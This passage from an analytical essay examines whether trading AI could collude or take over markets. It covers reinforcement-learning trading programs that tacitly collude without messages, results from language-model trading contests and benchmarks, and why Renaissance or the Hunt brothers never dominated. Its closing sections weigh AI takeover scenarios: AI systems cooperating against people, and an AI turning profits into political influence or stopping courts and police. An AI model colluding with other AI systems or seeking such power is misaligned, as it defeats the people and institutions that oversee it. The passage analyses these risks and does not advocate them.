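At first the programs often try random orders. Later they almost always choose the order with the highest Q.

When there was little random trading by others, the programs learned to hold back unless the price had moved unusually far, a sign that somebody had traded heavily. When it did, both programs traded heavily for about two periods, then held back again. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, roughly three-quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's profits. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

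When there was a lot of random trading, the programs held back for a different reason, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". An unlucky loss could permanently steer them away from heavy trading. Suppose heavy trading earns 5 on average and light trading earns 4, ignoring future profits, and each new result has a 1% weight in the program's estimate. A loss of 200 lowers the estimate for heavy trading to 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 200, or 2.95. The program switches to light trading, and once it stops experimenting, nothing corrects the mistake. A lucky gain of 200 raises the estimate to 6.95, but the program keeps trading heavily, so the estimate drifts back towards 5.

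In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the columnist Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement and these programs have none. Dou and colleagues point out that competition law largely misses this behaviour because it mostly looks for communication or shared intent.

Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems to cooperate against people, and these trading programs cooperated without exchanging messages. But their behavior took between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to stabilize, in a market whose rules never changed, and cooperation weakened as the number of programs grew. These results give some reason to expect AI systems to cooperate without communicating when they interact constantly, but very little reason to expect it in a revolt that can happen only once.

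### Language models as traders

General-purpose language models can start trading without millions of practice rounds. In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks in a contest called Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, GPT-5 finished with $4,126, and four of the six lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

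Nof1 then had eight models trade American technology shares in four contests over two weeks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models together lost about a third of their money. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests. The other seven models therefore had two profitable results out of 28. An earlier version of Grok had come fifth of six in the cryptocurrency contest.

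Other tests were more favourable. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat the 0.4% return from buying and holding shares for four months, and several earned more than 2%. *When Agents Trade* (2025) concludes that such agents can trade profitably in live markets, though no model was consistently best. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which ran for 50 days, found that success in one market didn't carry over to another, as one would expect if it came from luck or narrow specialisation.

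Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to tell luck from skill with 91 runs of six models over three periods of market history. The table compares the average returns of the three strongest performers in 2026, in runs that hid company names and dates, with those of a simple rule that buys rising shares and a fund that tracks the American market.

| | 2026 (rising market) | 2022 (falling market) | 2020 (crash and recovery) |
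|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one run per period) | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (one run per period) | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Market fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

The models did better in 2022 mostly because they held a lot of cash. In 2020 they sold near the bottom and bought back late. Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in a random setting, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Chance could therefore easily produce StockBench's gaps of a few points over four months. After allowing for general market movements and common investment styles, none of the 91 runs had a return that differed significantly from zero. The models' decisions were about as good as picking a random company from the same industry on the same day.

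Wang shows how a test can make a useless strategy look good. A simple rule that traded on company news earned 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. Many headlines had come out after the market closed, so the rule was sometimes trading on news that was not yet public. It lost 0.07% per trade when it could trade only at the first market opening after each headline was published. As in tests of forecasting, a model's memory can also inflate its results. When GPT-5.6 Luna guessed share movements without any data, the rank correlation between its guesses and the actual movements was 0.69 for 2022 and 0.25 for the period after its training.

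These were small and mid-sized models, so a flagship model might do better, and a single run could detect only a very large advantage, of about 14% a year or more. But the average over all the runs was −2.3% a year, so there was no sign of a smaller advantage that single runs had missed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes thousands of agents that users set up themselves, including 3,505 that traded real money for 21 days, and also finds no sign that they could predict prices.

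Public results may still understate what language models can do. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that anyone whose models started to win would keep quiet, since trading pays better than publicity. Medallion's history makes that plausible. For now, the published tests suggest that language models carry out a trading plan much better than they invent one. In Wang's experiments, one instruction to hold more cash in uncertain markets lowered a model's share holdings by 30 percentage points, and it did so in every comparison.

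### Why no trader has taken over the market

Renaissance's Medallion fund kept winning for 31 years, which is evidence against the idea that rivals always catch up quickly. But those wins did not bring Renaissance close to controlling the market, which is equally strong evidence against the idea that a lasting lead in prediction grows into control of everything.

Limits on size explain much of this, but they apply to one strategy in one market. Renaissance's owners could spend their profits on anything, and an AI that earned billions could put them into computers, companies or political influence, where its own trades wouldn't use up the advantage. It would then face the opposition that other growing powers face, which may limit it more than share prices do, or much less.

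Competition among machines would still restrain an AI attempting a takeover if the rival machines worked for people, as trading programs do by earning money for the firms that run them. This protection would be weaker if many of the programs ran on the same underlying model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* warns that such programs may share their errors, and a market that can absorb many unrelated mistakes may not cope when its programs all make the same one.

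Regulation matters most when somebody tries to dominate a market. In 1979 and early 1980, the brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt bought so much silver, partly with borrowed money, that its price rose from about $6 to almost $50 an ounce. In January 1980 the New York exchange restricted further purchases. The price collapsed, and by late March the brothers could not pay their brokers. The exchange changed the rules because the Hunts were winning, and the regulator might do the same to the coach company.

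Traders accept such decisions because courts and police can enforce them. In a takeover attempt, those institutions would be among the AI's opponents, and this limit would not apply to an AI strong enough to stop them from acting.
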